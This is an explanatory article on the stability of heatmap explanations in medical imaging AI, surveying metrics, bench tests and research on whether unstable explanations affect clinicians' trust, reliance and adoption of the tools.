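# Explanation Stability and Clinical Trust in Medical Imaging AI

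## Explanations of AI image readings, and four ways they can vary

Artificial intelligence (AI) software now helps radiologists read mammograms, find lung nodules and flag bleeding in the brain. Most of these tools are neural networks, programs that learn from large collections of labelled images. A network holds millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why the network classified a particular scan as abnormal. Many tools therefore show an explanation next to the finding. In radiology this is usually a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the image regions that supposedly drove the AI's output. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists by Aktas, Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and Bagci, cites a count of 490 radiology studies of deep learning from 2016 to early 2021. Of these, 179 included some explanation method, and only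 one formally measured how good the explanations were.

Explanations can change even when nothing clinically important has changed, and explanation stability is the degree to which they stay the same in such cases. Many writers on medical AI hold that unstable explanations reduce clinicians' trust and slow the technology's adoption. Each term in that claim has several meanings, and the evidence for the claim depends a good deal on which meaning a study measured.

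### From radiograph to score and heatmap

Suppose an AI tool analyzes the chest radiograph of a patient with fever and a cough. The tool returns "pneumonia, 0.82" and a red patch over the lower right lung. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) described an early system of this kind, whose design is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

CheXNet is a convolutional neural network that passes the image through 121 layers, most of which slide small filters over the output of earlier layers. The software first shrinks the radiograph to 224 × 224 pixels. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each recording how strongly one learned visual pattern appears at each place. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt CheXNet and worked with 7 × 7 grids,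 so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels. The network averages each feature map to a single number, multiplies that number by a learned weight and adds up the results. A final function converts the total into the score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

Researchers judge such scores by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen radiograph with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. The version of CheXNet that covers 14 diseases reached 0.768 for pneumonia. AUC does not depend on where in the image the evidence lay.

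The heatmap is a by-product of the same arithmetic. CheXNet's training labels came from the text of radiology reports, which an automatic system had sorted by disease, and they carried no marks for location. But Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, had noticed that one can leave out the averaging step and do the weighted sum cell by cell:

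M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y)

Here fₖ(x, y) is the value of feature map k at one cell, and wₖ is the weight of that map for pneumonia. In a made-up example, a map for hazy patches has a value of 3 at some cell and a weight of 2, and a map for sharp rib edges has a value of 1 there and a weight of −1. The cell's heat is then 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The heat values of all the cells add up to the raw score (up to a constant factor), so they break the score down by location. The software then enlarges the grid of heat values to the size of the radiograph and colours it in. Zhou and colleagues named the result a class activation map.

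Class activation mapping works only for networks that end in an average and a weighted sum. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extended it to other networks by taking the weights from gradients. A gradient measures how much the pneumonia score would rise if one value in a feature map rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map, uses the averages as weights in a sum of the maps, and sets negative values to zero, which leaves only the regions that raise the score. On a network like CheXNet, the weights match those of class activation mapping. The resulting maps are coarse. In the networks the paper describes they have 14 × 14 cells, so the smooth red area a radiologist sees over the lung is enlarged from 196 numbers, or from 49 if the map is 7 × 7.

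Research papers still commonly pair a confidence score with a map. One example from *FLIFuse*, a network that distinguishes viral from bacterial pneumonia, shows a viral case with a confidence score of 98.31% above a Grad-CAM map.

### Boxes, cases, features and sentences

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, sorted the explanations in machine learning papers into 14 types. Besides heatmaps, four of these types matter most for medical images.

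A tool may draw a box around the suspicious region, with a hard edge instead of a heatmap's gradual one. It may show similar past cases or learned prototypes, such as earlier opacities that resemble this one and turned out to be pneumonia. It may list named features, such as the spiky margin of a lung nodule, with a number for how much each one counted. Vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, can write reasons in sentences. The 2026 review warns that these sentences look like a record of the model's reasoning but may be a rationalisation composed afterwards.

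What counts as a change depends on the explanation's form. A box may move or grow, a retrieved case may be replaced by another, and a list of features may be reordered. Written reasons are harder to compare, because phrases such as "opacity in the right lower lobe" and "hazy area at the right base" share few words but describe the same thing.

### Four kinds of variation

Suppose a technician repeats our patient's radiograph because the first one was slightly tilted. The lungs are the same and the score barely changes, but the red patch moves from the lower lobe to the edge of the heart. This is a failure of **input stability**, which concerns small changes to the image while the model and the explanation method stay fixed. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) lists noise, small rotations and shifts as the everyday causes. Nauta and colleagues add the condition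 that the model's response to the two images should be nearly identical. If the score falls from 0.82 to 0.40, a different heatmap may be accurate, and the problem is in the model. The test also does not apply to a follow-up radiograph taken three days later, when the pneumonia may really have spread.

**Model stability** is whether an image's explanation stays the same when the model is retrained or replaced. After a hospital installs a software update with a retrained network, the AUC may be as good as before and an archived radiograph may get the same score, but the heatmap may highlight a different area. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested this by training one network design twice from different random starting values and by comparing two different designs. They acknowledge that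 the heatmaps don't have to match, but call some robustness across models "an ideal trait". Nauta and colleagues cite the narrower requirement that networks trained from different random starts should give the same explanation when they follow the same reasoning. Two networks can also reach the same score from different evidence in the image. In that case both heatmaps are right, and the radiology department might want to know that the update changed which evidence the network uses.

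The vendor could instead keep the same network and replace Grad-CAM with LIME, a method that hides parts of the image and records how the score changes. The two methods define importance differently, so their maps can differ for the same radiograph and the same model. **Method agreement** is how closely the maps match. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work, and 21 had run into disagreements. The interviewees said that two explanations disagree when their top features differ, come in a different order, or count in opposite directions (for the finding in one, against it in the other). Almost all of them, 24 of 25, thought that raw importance values from different methods could not be compared. Krishna and colleagues used these answers to build several scores. The simplest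 is the share of top features in common, so two lists of five that share three features score 0.6. The interviewees worked for American technology and finance companies, so their answers show that people who build models often meet the problem, but not how often clinicians would.

**Run-to-run stability** is whether a system gives the same explanation when nothing has changed, such as when a radiologist closes a case and reopens it. On a fixed network, Grad-CAM gives the same map every time because its calculation involves no randomness. LIME chooses at random which regions to hide, so its explanations can differ between runs. A vision-language model usually chooses its words partly at random too, so it might write "consolidation in the right lower lobe" on the first run and "patchy opacities at both bases" on the second, which are different findings to a physician.

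Terminology varies across the literature. Lago and colleagues use "consistency" for input stability. Nauta and colleagues use that word mainly for identical inputs and "continuity" for similar ones, while Arun and colleagues use "repeatability" and "reproducibility" for their two tests of model stability. "Robustness" often refers to the prediction alone, and a robust prediction can still come with an unstable heatmap. In *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, for example, Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026) call a system robust if it keeps performing when data are noisy or missing.

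### Putting a number on the change

Tests of heatmaps often use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures by brightness, contrast and structure. Identical pictures score 1 and pictures with no structural similarity score 0. Arun and colleagues used the midpoint, 0.5, as a lenient minimum for heatmap methods. Blank areas count too, so if two maps have small hot spots in opposite lungs, their agreement over the rest of the picture raises the SSIM.

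Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two marked regions share, divided by the total area they cover together. If two maps mark 400 pixels each and share 200, they cover 400 + 400 − 200 = 600 pixels together, so the IoU is 200/600, or 0.33. To compute IoU from heatmaps, someone must first choose how high a pixel's value must be for it to count as marked. When they turned heatmaps into boxes, Zhou and colleagues set this cut-off at 20% of the maximum value, and Selvaraju and colleagues set it at 15%.

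These figures may be less serious than they sound. A square 20 pixels wide produces them when it shifts sideways by 10 pixels, less than 5% of the width of a 224-pixel radiograph. Within a large area of pneumonia, that shift would not matter to a radiologist. A shift of the same size from the lung onto the border of the heart could suggest another diagnosis, even though the IoU would also be 0.33.

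### Stable and wrong

Lago and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration say an explanation should have four properties: stability, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. An explanation can have any of these without the others.

Plausibility is how closely the explanation matches what an expert would point to. Work by Zech and colleagues suggests how a heatmap could be stable but implausible. They pooled radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, where 1.2% did. These rates were so far apart that ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. A network that they trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites, and its activation maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view.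 A pneumonia network that used the token would highlight that corner on the first radiograph, on the repeat and on every other image with the token in the same place, so its heatmaps would score very well on stability despite having nothing to do with the lungs. That a pneumonia network would use the token is an inference, since the maps came from the network trained to name hospitals. But Zech and colleagues also made the pneumonia rates of the two hospitals artificially unequal, and the networks that they trained on those images did better on new images from the same two hospitals and no better, or worse, on images from a third, as would be expected if the networks had learned to recognise the hospital.

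Fidelity, or faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used. A heatmap with a bright corner is faithful if the model relied on that corner, even if the model is a bad one. An explanation can also match the reference boxes without being faithful. As a baseline, Arun and colleagues averaged all the boxes marking pneumonia in a training set and laid the resulting shape over every new radiograph. The shape didn't depend on the model or the patient, yet it matched the reference boxes better than seven of the eight heatmap methods they tested.

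A well-known test of fidelity is to randomize a model's learned weights and see whether its explanations change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this layer by layer and found that the maps from one popular method, Guided Backpropagation, did not change. A map that stays the same when the weights are randomized can hardly describe what the model learned. It is unsettled whether this criticism of Guided Backpropagation is correct. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) treats the original comparison as open to confounding, and in modified checks on custom tasks, Guided Backpropagation did as well as plain gradients. On chest radiographs, Arun and colleagues found that the method's maps changed enough to pass the randomization test.

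An explanation is useful if it helps a clinician do the job better or faster, and showing this requires a study in which clinicians work with and without it. A heatmap could cover the diseased lobe on every repeat and reflect exactly what the network used, but still not help a physician who can already see the opacity and wants to know whether the cause is bacterial, and so whether antibiotics will help.

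### Trust, reliance and adoption

In most of this research, trust means a person's stated belief that the AI is dependable. Researchers measure it with questionnaires, for example by asking radiologists to rate their agreement with "I can depend on this system" on a scale from one to seven.

Reliance is how often a person follows the AI's advice. Counting every agreement with the AI overstates reliance, because a radiologist who would have diagnosed pneumonia anyway did not rely on the AI. Careful experiments therefore record the person's own answer before showing the AI's, then count how often the person changes it.

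High reliance is good only if the AI is right. If an AI reads 80 of 100 radiographs correctly, a reader who always follows it also gets 80 right. A reader who follows it on 72 of the 80 correct calls and overrules it on 15 of the 20 wrong ones gets 87 right, though she relies on it only 77 times. Her reliance is more appropriate because she more often follows the AI when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. To measure appropriate reliance, a study needs a reliable diagnosis for every image and a fair number of cases that the AI gets wrong. The 2026 review also describes automation bias, in which people defer to the AI despite contrary evidence, and notes that a persuasive explanation may make it worse. A drop in trust can therefore help the patient if an unstable heatmap makes a reader doubt a wrong call.

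Adoption is the purchase and routine use of a tool. Measures of adoption include the number of hospitals that have installed the tool, the share of eligible scans it processes, and how often clinicians open its results. These measures may not reflect how much clinicians trust the tool. Radiologists may ignore the heatmaps of a tool their hospital has bought, or think well of one it never buys.

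## The argument that unstable explanations cost clinicians' trust

In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) of Singapore Health Services write, "Unstable explanations undermine clinician trust even when predictions remain correct." Their position paper includes an experiment on chest X-ray networks, but no clinicians took part, so the claim about trust rests on reasoning and on the works they cite.

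Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Explanations vary when nothing clinically relevant has changed.
2. Clinicians meet this variation in their work.
3. They read it as a fault in the AI and trust the AI less.
4. Clinicians who trust the AI less use it less.
5. This loss is harmful, because the AI's predictions were sound.

Researchers can test the first premise with only images and software. The next three are about people, and the last depends on how accurate the AI is and how well clinicians perform without it.

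### The works behind the claim

Elangovan and Ting make their claim in reply to people who think accurate predictions are enough. Just before it, they cite four works that they say identify trustworthy explanations as "a prerequisite for clinical adoption". Two of these works, both position papers from 2021, argue nearly the opposite.

In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue against what they describe as a near-consensus that explanations will bring trust and adoption. They conclude that regulators should probably not make explainability "a hard and fast requirement" for medical devices. They write that an explanation algorithm should ordinarily give similar explanations for similar inputs, and that if a change of a few pixels produced a competing explanation, a doctor "would naturally question that algorithm". This is the closest they come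 to claiming that unstable explanations cost clinicians' trust. They offer no data for the point, and they use it as a reason not to require explanations at all.

In the other position paper, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam caution against requiring explanations of clinical AI and recommend rigorous validation instead. Ghassemi worries about too much trust. Her research suggests that physicians may "over-trust" tools whose decisions have been made to look more transparent, and so make more errors, according to the University of Toronto's *Making AI more 'explainable' in health-care settings may lead to more mistakes*. MIT News quotes a study she co-authored as finding that explanations of individual decisions are unreliable or sometimes superficial.

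The remaining two works are a survey of clinicians by Bienefeld and colleagues and a guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Elangovan and Ting cite the survey elsewhere for its finding that clinicians often consider technical explanations a poor match for clinical reasoning. The FDA document covers predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer sets out future changes to its software in advance. This topic is only loosely related to what makes a radiologist trust a heatmap.

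Elangovan and Ting also write that dependence on the explanation method "further erodes confidence", right after citing *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* by Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022). That study compared seven heatmap methods with human experts at locating disease, and all seven did significantly worse. It is good evidence that heatmaps are often implausible, but it did not measure anyone's confidence.

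In their introduction, Elangovan and Ting cite the same two position papers for a different point, that inconsistent explanations may mislead clinical judgment, which is much closer to the papers' arguments. The claim about lost trust may still be true, but these sources contain little support for it beyond one sentence about what a doctor would naturally do.

### When an explanation ought to change

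The first premise has good support from bench tests. Lago and colleagues, for example, found that heatmaps on synthetic mammograms shifted with the radiation dose and the rotation of the image while the model's accuracy stayed stable. The phrase "nothing clinically relevant has changed" is a problem, though, because an explanation is supposed to describe the model, and the basis for the model's output may differ between two images that look alike to a radiologist.

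*ExSum* (2022), a paper on how people get from explanations of single cases to an understanding of a model, illustrates this with a decision tree, a model that works through a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose such a tree assesses lung nodules and first checks whether the nodule is wider than 8 mm. If it is, the tree checks the margin next, and if not, it checks how fast the nodule has grown. The tree may rate an 8.1 mm nodule and a 7.9 mm nodule as suspicious, the larger because of its spiky margin and the smaller because of its growth. A faithful explanation has to differ between the two, because the same reasons would be wrong for at least one of them.

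A stability score alone can't distinguish a bad explanation from a good explanation of an erratic model. *ExSum* also notes that erratic models are harder to understand, because the user can't find a pattern that holds from one case to the next. A clinician might reasonably dislike a tool that switches reasons at 8 mm, but the problem would be in the model. The premise still holds, but applying it requires checking that the model's reasons, or at least its output, stayed the same.

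A similar objection applies when two explanation methods disagree about one image and one model. On this view, the disagreement is informative because the methods measure different things. Suppose the opacity in our patient's lower lobe is so obvious that the pneumonia score is already close to its maximum. Making the opacity slightly denser would hardly raise the score, so a gradient-based method may give the region little heat. Hiding the whole region would sharply lower the score, so a method that hides regions would give it a lot of heat. Both maps are correct, and together they show more about the network than either does alone.

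Elangovan and Ting partly accept this. They reply that if methods measure different things, nobody should call an explanation stable without naming the method, and that a clinician who receives two conflicting maps still has to decide what to do. Both points seem right. But they also write that highlighting different regions across methods "signals inconsistency in model reasoning", which does not follow, because the model's reasoning is the same for both maps when only the method changes.

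In *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025), the philosophers of science Schuster and Boge suggest a rule for when disagreement between methods counts against an explanation. The methods must have the same goal, and their outputs must be convertible to a common form, for instance by turning a list of feature scores into a heatmap. If two such methods disagree, at least one of them is probably wrong. Disagreement between methods with different goals isn't evidence of a fault, though a radiologist who doesn't know what each map measures may well think it is.

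### What reaches the reading room

A radiologist normally sees one heatmap per image. Hospitals don't make the altered copies that researchers use to test input stability. Elangovan and Ting compared two stages of training and two explanation methods, but a hospital gets the finished network with whatever method the vendor chose. Clinicians may therefore never see most of the instability in the research literature, even if it is real.

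Clinicians may still see unstable explanations when technicians repeat images, patients return for follow-up, or vendors update their software. Elangovan and Ting add the case of two FDA-cleared devices that differ only in their explanation method and so give contradictory reasons for the same prediction. Over several months, a radiologist may also notice that the tool explains similar patients differently, but only if she remembers heatmaps from weeks earlier. Elangovan and Ting quote a figure that 84% of users encounter conflicting explanations, but it comes from Krishna and colleagues' interviews with data scientists, so it doesn't show how often clinicians encounter them.

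Suppose a radiologist does see the red patch jump to the border of the heart while the score stays at 0.82. She could decide that the AI is unreliable, or that only the heatmap is unreliable and go on using the score. The third premise holds only if distrust spreads from the explanation to the prediction. Babic and colleagues don't claim that it does. The doctor they describe would question the algorithm that generates the explanations. Blaming the heatmap might often be correct, too, since the model gave both images the same score.

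Explanations may also matter less to trust than the argument implies. *Not someone, but something* (2025), an essay on trust in medical AI, mentions a clinical study in which detailed visual explanations raised neither trust nor satisfaction. If showing a heatmap doesn't raise clinicians' trust, instability in the heatmap may not lower it.

Trust may be easier to lose than to gain. In a study of nephrologists and obstetricians, *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports "immediate, catastrophic drops in trust" when the tool gave illogical weights to patient features. The clinicians did not just disregard the explanation. However, the tool did not interpret images, and the clinicians were reacting to explanations that made no sense rather than to explanations that changed. A heatmap that moves from the lung to the patient's shoulder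 may have the same effect, but one that moves between two plausible parts of the lung may not. Change alone could still matter because, according to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), people expect similar cases to have similar reasons. Only experiments can show whether clinicians expect this of AI tools and trust them less when they don't meet that expectation.

### From less trust to less use

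People often use things they don't much trust. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that AI systems can be relied on but can't be trusted at all. He means the kind of trust patients place in a doctor, which is more than a questionnaire measures. But if he is right, AI could be widely used without being trusted.

Clinicians can also ignore an AI for reasons unrelated to its explanations. *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025), a report on discussions at a research symposium, mentions a study in which clinicians disregarded 20% of an AI's predictions even when all of them were accurate. The symposium participants suggested that accepting the AI's advice can feel like admitting a mistake. A more stable heatmap would not stop a radiologist from ignoring the AI out of professional pride.

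These examples show that trust is one of several reasons clinicians use an AI tool, and how much it matters probably depends on how the hospital has set up the tool. A radiologist who has to click a button to see the AI's reading could easily click less often if she loses trust in it. But if the software sorts her worklist before she sits down, she uses it whether or not she trusts it.

Evidence that clinicians dislike opaque tools does not show that they dislike unstable explanations, so the many statements that unexplained AI struggles to win acceptance do not fill this gap. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2026), for example, warns that users may see AI outputs as black boxes, which "limits trust and hinders clinical adoption", but this concerns opacity. The two complaints can require opposite changes to the product. A vendor could eliminate instability by removing the heatmap, but that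 would make the tool more opaque.

### When lost trust does harm

Elangovan and Ting ensured that the fifth premise held by analysing only images that all of their networks had classified correctly. A radiologist can't select cases this way because she doesn't yet know which of the AI's classifications are correct. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) points out that people both over-trust and under-trust automated systems, and that either can harm patients. A fall in trust is harmful only if people didn't over-trust the system to begin with.

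Suppose an AI reads 100 cases and unstable heatmaps lead a radiologist to disregard it in 10 of them. If the AI is right in 95 cases, she disregards at least five correct calls, even if all five of its errors are among the 10. If heatmaps are no more unstable on wrong calls than on right ones, she disregards nine or ten correct calls. If the AI is right in only 70 cases and instability is concentrated on its 30 errors, she may do better by doubting it. Whether patients benefit also depends on how well she reads those 10 cases by herself.

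So the premise is most plausible when the tool is very accurate and the instability is unrelated to error. Whether instability is unrelated to error is still an open question. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) examines a related link, between a model's uncertainty and the robustness of its explanations. It proposes rejecting explanations when the model's epistemic uncertainty is high, meaning that the model has had too little relevant training data to make a reliable prediction. One of its demonstrations uses a standard dataset of glass samples, so the idea still needs testing on medical images. If instability in radiology does accompany uncertainty, an unstable heatmap is a useful warning that radiologists should pay attention to.

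### The view that validated accuracy is enough

The most direct challenge to this argument is that explanations never made medical AI trustworthy. Babic and colleagues describe the typical explanation as the output of a second algorithm that imitates the first one's predictions but can't match them perfectly. Users then feel they understand the AI when they understand only the imitation, a state the authors call "ersatz understanding". This description fits LIME better than Grad-CAM, which calculates its map from the network's own values. But a radiologist can misread a Grad-CAM map as easily as any other, and the authors' other warnings, about overconfidence and misleading stories, apply to both methods.

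Babic and colleagues compare medical AI to prescription drugs. Many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug, but they are justified in prescribing it because they know that the FDA approved it and that other experts use it. For AI, Babic and colleagues would therefore put more weight on clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, and less on explanations. When they wrote, most AI devices had come to market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale and usually involves no trial. They make an exception for decisions about fairness, such as which patients get access to a limited number of dialysis machines, where they would accept some loss of accuracy for a model simple enough to understand directly.

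*To explain or not to explain?*, a review of clinical decision support systems, collects similar arguments. One is that health professionals would rather make good use of information from a trustworthy source than fully understand how the source produced it. The review also mentions experimental evidence that explanations may not make people more likely to follow an AI and may make its wrong predictions harder to recognise.

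Schuster and Boge object that it is unclear when testing has been sufficient and diverse enough to justify trust. The pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues did well at the hospitals they had trained on and less well elsewhere, so ordinary validation would have made them look more reliable than they were. A practical objection is that an accurate prediction helps nobody if the clinician ignores it, so a slightly less accurate tool that she understands could do more good.

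Elangovan and Ting reply that unstable explanations cost clinicians' trust, but this assumes the point in dispute. People who think validated accuracy is enough already doubt that explanations do much for trust. Repeating the claim won't persuade them, though evidence from clinicians might. The two sides are also closer than they look, because Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask how a device performs "in the hands of its intended users". If unstable explanations make those users perform worse, a good trial of the complete product would reflect that in its result, even if nobody measured stability separately.

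### Trust the explanation has not earned

Another argument from instability doesn't depend on how clinicians react. If an explanation changes for no good reason, it is a poor guide to what the model did, and people should trust it less. This argument is normative because it concerns what clinicians ought to do, whereas the argument with five premises is descriptive and predicts what they will do. Authors often conflate the two, but the danger in the descriptive argument is that clinicians notice the instability and abandon a good tool, while the danger in the normative one is that they don't notice it and believe an explanation they shouldn't.

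Much of the literature fits the normative version of the argument better. In a preprint on healthcare AI, Cina, Repetto and colleagues warn that explanations which change drastically after small changes to the input could lead to misdiagnosis or inappropriate treatment, which would require someone to believe the explanations. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* lists instability among the weaknesses that undermine the "epistemic security" explanations are supposed to provide. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports Ghassemi's concern that people perceive explainable AI as more trustworthy even when it is less accurate.

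Schuster and Boge give the normative argument its most exact form. Let z stand for a case, meaning an image together with the AI's output for it, and let X(z) be the explanation of that case. A distance d′ measures how different two cases are, and another distance d measures how different their explanations are. A sound explanation method should then meet two conditions:

d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) < ε ⇒ d(X(zᵢ), X(zⱼ)) < δ

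d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) > ε′ ⇒ d(X(zᵢ), X(zⱼ)) > δ′

In words, similar cases get similar explanations, and clearly different cases get different ones. The thresholds ε, δ, ε′ and δ′ depend on the context. For our patient, the original and repeated radiographs are close and have nearly the same score, so their heatmaps should be close as well. A healthy patient's radiograph with a score of 0.03 should get a different map. Schuster and Boge allow exceptions to the second condition, since two quite different patients may both have pneumonia in the same place. Their relaxed version requires only that such coincidences be rare.

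The second condition rules out explanations that are stable because they ignore the case. The averaged box that Arun and colleagues laid over every radiograph is an extreme example. It meets the first condition because it never moves, but it fails the second. A more dangerous example occurs when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to see, but enough to change how the AI classifies it. An explanation method that responds only to how the image looks would give both versions the same heatmap and hide the AI's weakness.

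The two nodules on either side of 8 mm are similar in both image and output, so the first condition would count a faithful change of explanation between them as a failure. Schuster and Boge compare inputs and outputs because these are observable, whereas the model's reasons are what the explanation is supposed to reveal. They acknowledge that their case is conceptual. Failures of stability give grounds for doubt, but it remains to be shown how often an explanation that meets the conditions is correct.

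They would also check each explanation against other methods with the same goal. Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, explains why agreement between methods is useful. If two independent methods are each wrong one time in five, both are wrong only one time in 25. But this calculation fails if the methods share a weakness. Many heatmap methods use the same gradients, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

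Hancox-Li also explains that the need for stability depends on how an explanation is used. An engineer checking one network needs an explanation of that network, even if another, equally accurate network would give a different one. A physician who takes the heatmap as a clue about the disease needs an explanation that holds across equally accurate networks, because one that doesn't may reflect an accident of training. Having several equally accurate models also creates what Hancox-Li calls a moral hazard, since an organisation can choose the model whose explanations people will find most acceptable. A vendor with 10 equally accurate networks could sell the one with the neatest heatmaps, and radiologists would have no way of knowing that the others existed.

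### Why the two arguments need different tests

To test the descriptive argument, researchers would need to show clinicians the same predictions with either stable or unstable explanations, then record whether they noticed the difference, how much they trusted the AI and how often they followed it. If trust and use were the same with both kinds of explanation, that would seriously weaken the argument, however badly the explanations had scored in technical tests.

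That result would not affect the normative argument. Whether an explanation deserves trust depends on how it behaves when the image, the model or the method changes, and researchers can measure this without involving clinicians. If physicians don't notice that an explanation has failed such tests, they are probably trusting it more than they should. A study of whether their trust is appropriate would need to test which explanations are unreliable and compare clinicians' reliance on them with those results.

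The same finding can count as a harm on the descriptive argument and a success on the normative one. If radiologists stop consulting an unstable heatmap but keep using the score, they have lost trust in part of the product, which the vendor may want to prevent, but on the normative argument they have done exactly what they should. The vendor might well keep their trust by smoothing the heatmaps until they hardly varied between images. But if the smoothing hid real changes in what the network was using, the radiologists would be trusting a worse explanation than before.

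## Bench tests that alter the image or the prompt

Bench tests of explanation stability began with everyday photographs. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) randomly made each pixel slightly brighter or darker in 512 images that a network had classified correctly. The predicted labels stayed the same, but with all three heatmap methods they tried, fewer than 30% of an image's 1,000 most important pixels, on average, were still in the top 1,000. Changes they calculated to disturb the heatmap altered it far more. In a photograph of a truck, one such change moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck. They also tested explanations by example, which identify the training images that most influenced a prediction. After a calculated change to a picture of a sunflower, the method identified pink and red roses instead of yellow flowers, although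 the network's confidence in "sunflower" had increased.

### Maps that should move and maps that should stay

A heatmap can fail by changing when the prediction hasn't, or by staying the same when the prediction has changed. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested for both faults on 191,229 chest radiographs from the public CheXpert collection and 7,022 MRI images from a brain tumour dataset. They trained standard convolutional networks and applied seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image.

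In the test of what they call sensitivity, they altered images so that the prediction changed, and checked whether the heatmap changed with it. In the test of robustness, they altered images so as to change the heatmap, and checked whether the prediction had changed enough to justify it. They scored both with the prediction–saliency correlation (PSC). *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI* (2023), a short description of the same work, defines this as the Pearson correlation between changes in the prediction and changes in the map:

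PSC = Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)² · Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)²]

Here pᵢ is how much the prediction changed for image i, sᵢ is how much its heatmap changed, and p̄ and s̄ are the averages over all images. The score runs from −1 to +1. In a made-up example, the predictions for three radiographs change by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. If their heatmaps change by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the two rise together and the PSC is 1. If the heatmaps change by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, the PSC is 0, because the heatmap changes have no overall tendency to rise or fall as the prediction changes get larger.

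On the chest radiographs, the highest PSC was 0.25 for sensitivity (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.38) and 0.12 for robustness (0.0 to 0.25). Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity associated with the other, so even these best results correspond to shares of only about 6% and 1.4%.

These are worst-case figures, since Zhang and colleagues designed the altered images so that predictions and maps would not change together. A repeat radiograph with a slight tilt could give much better results. The robustness figure is also hard to interpret. The predictions were supposed to stay constant in that test, and a correlation with something that hardly varies tends to be low regardless of how the heatmaps change. Even a method whose maps never changed wouldn't score 1, because the formula would divide by zero. The SSIM between the old and new maps, which the study also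 reports, measures robustness more directly.

The result closest to a hospital's situation comes from a test of a commercial vendor's research prototype. Zhang and colleagues had no access to its internal workings, but they could still alter radiographs so that its AUC fell by 8.6% (for example, from 0.90 to about 0.82) while its heatmaps stayed the same. A radiologist using the prototype on those images would have seen nothing in the heatmaps to make her doubt the worse predictions. This result covers only one prototype under deliberate attack.

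Two radiologists also looked at 270 pairs of chest radiographs and correctly identified the altered image less than 44.8% of the time, whereas guessing would succeed half the time. The alterations were therefore about as close as a bench test can get to changing nothing clinically relevant.

### How a score and its heatmap come apart

Many heatmap methods rely on gradients, which describe the slope of the score rather than its value. This difference is enough to produce both faults that Zhang and colleagues tested for.

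Suppose a very simple model calculates the pneumonia score by doubling *a*, the brightness of our patient's lower lobe. If *a* falls from 0.45 to 0.10, the score falls from 0.90 to 0.20, but the gradient map is identical because the slope is 2 in both cases. The map correctly shows how much the score changes for a small change in brightness, although few radiologists would guess that this is what it measures.

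Now suppose the model's score is the brightness of the lobe (*a*) or the border of the heart (*b*), whichever is brighter. If *a* is 0.81 and *b* is 0.80, the score is 0.81, and all the heat is on the lobe because a tiny change would affect the score only there. If a little noise raises *b* to 0.82, the score rises only to 0.82, but all the heat moves to the border of the heart. Real networks contain many such switches. Ghorbani and colleagues describe the networks' decision boundaries as roughly straight pieces with many transitions, and images near a transition have the most fragile explanations.

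They also give the general form of the problem. If S is the score, x the image and δ a small change to it, the gradient changes by approximately

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

where H, the Hessian matrix, records how the slope at each pixel depends on the brightness of every other pixel. In a model that only multiplies pixels by fixed weights and adds them up, H is zero and the heatmap of gradients never changes. In a deep network H is not zero, and changes too small to see at any one pixel can add up over thousands of them. Larger images should therefore have more fragile explanations, and Ghorbani and colleagues did find that a dataset of small pictures was harder to disturb than one of larger photographs. Medical images are often larger still, although many networks shrink them first.

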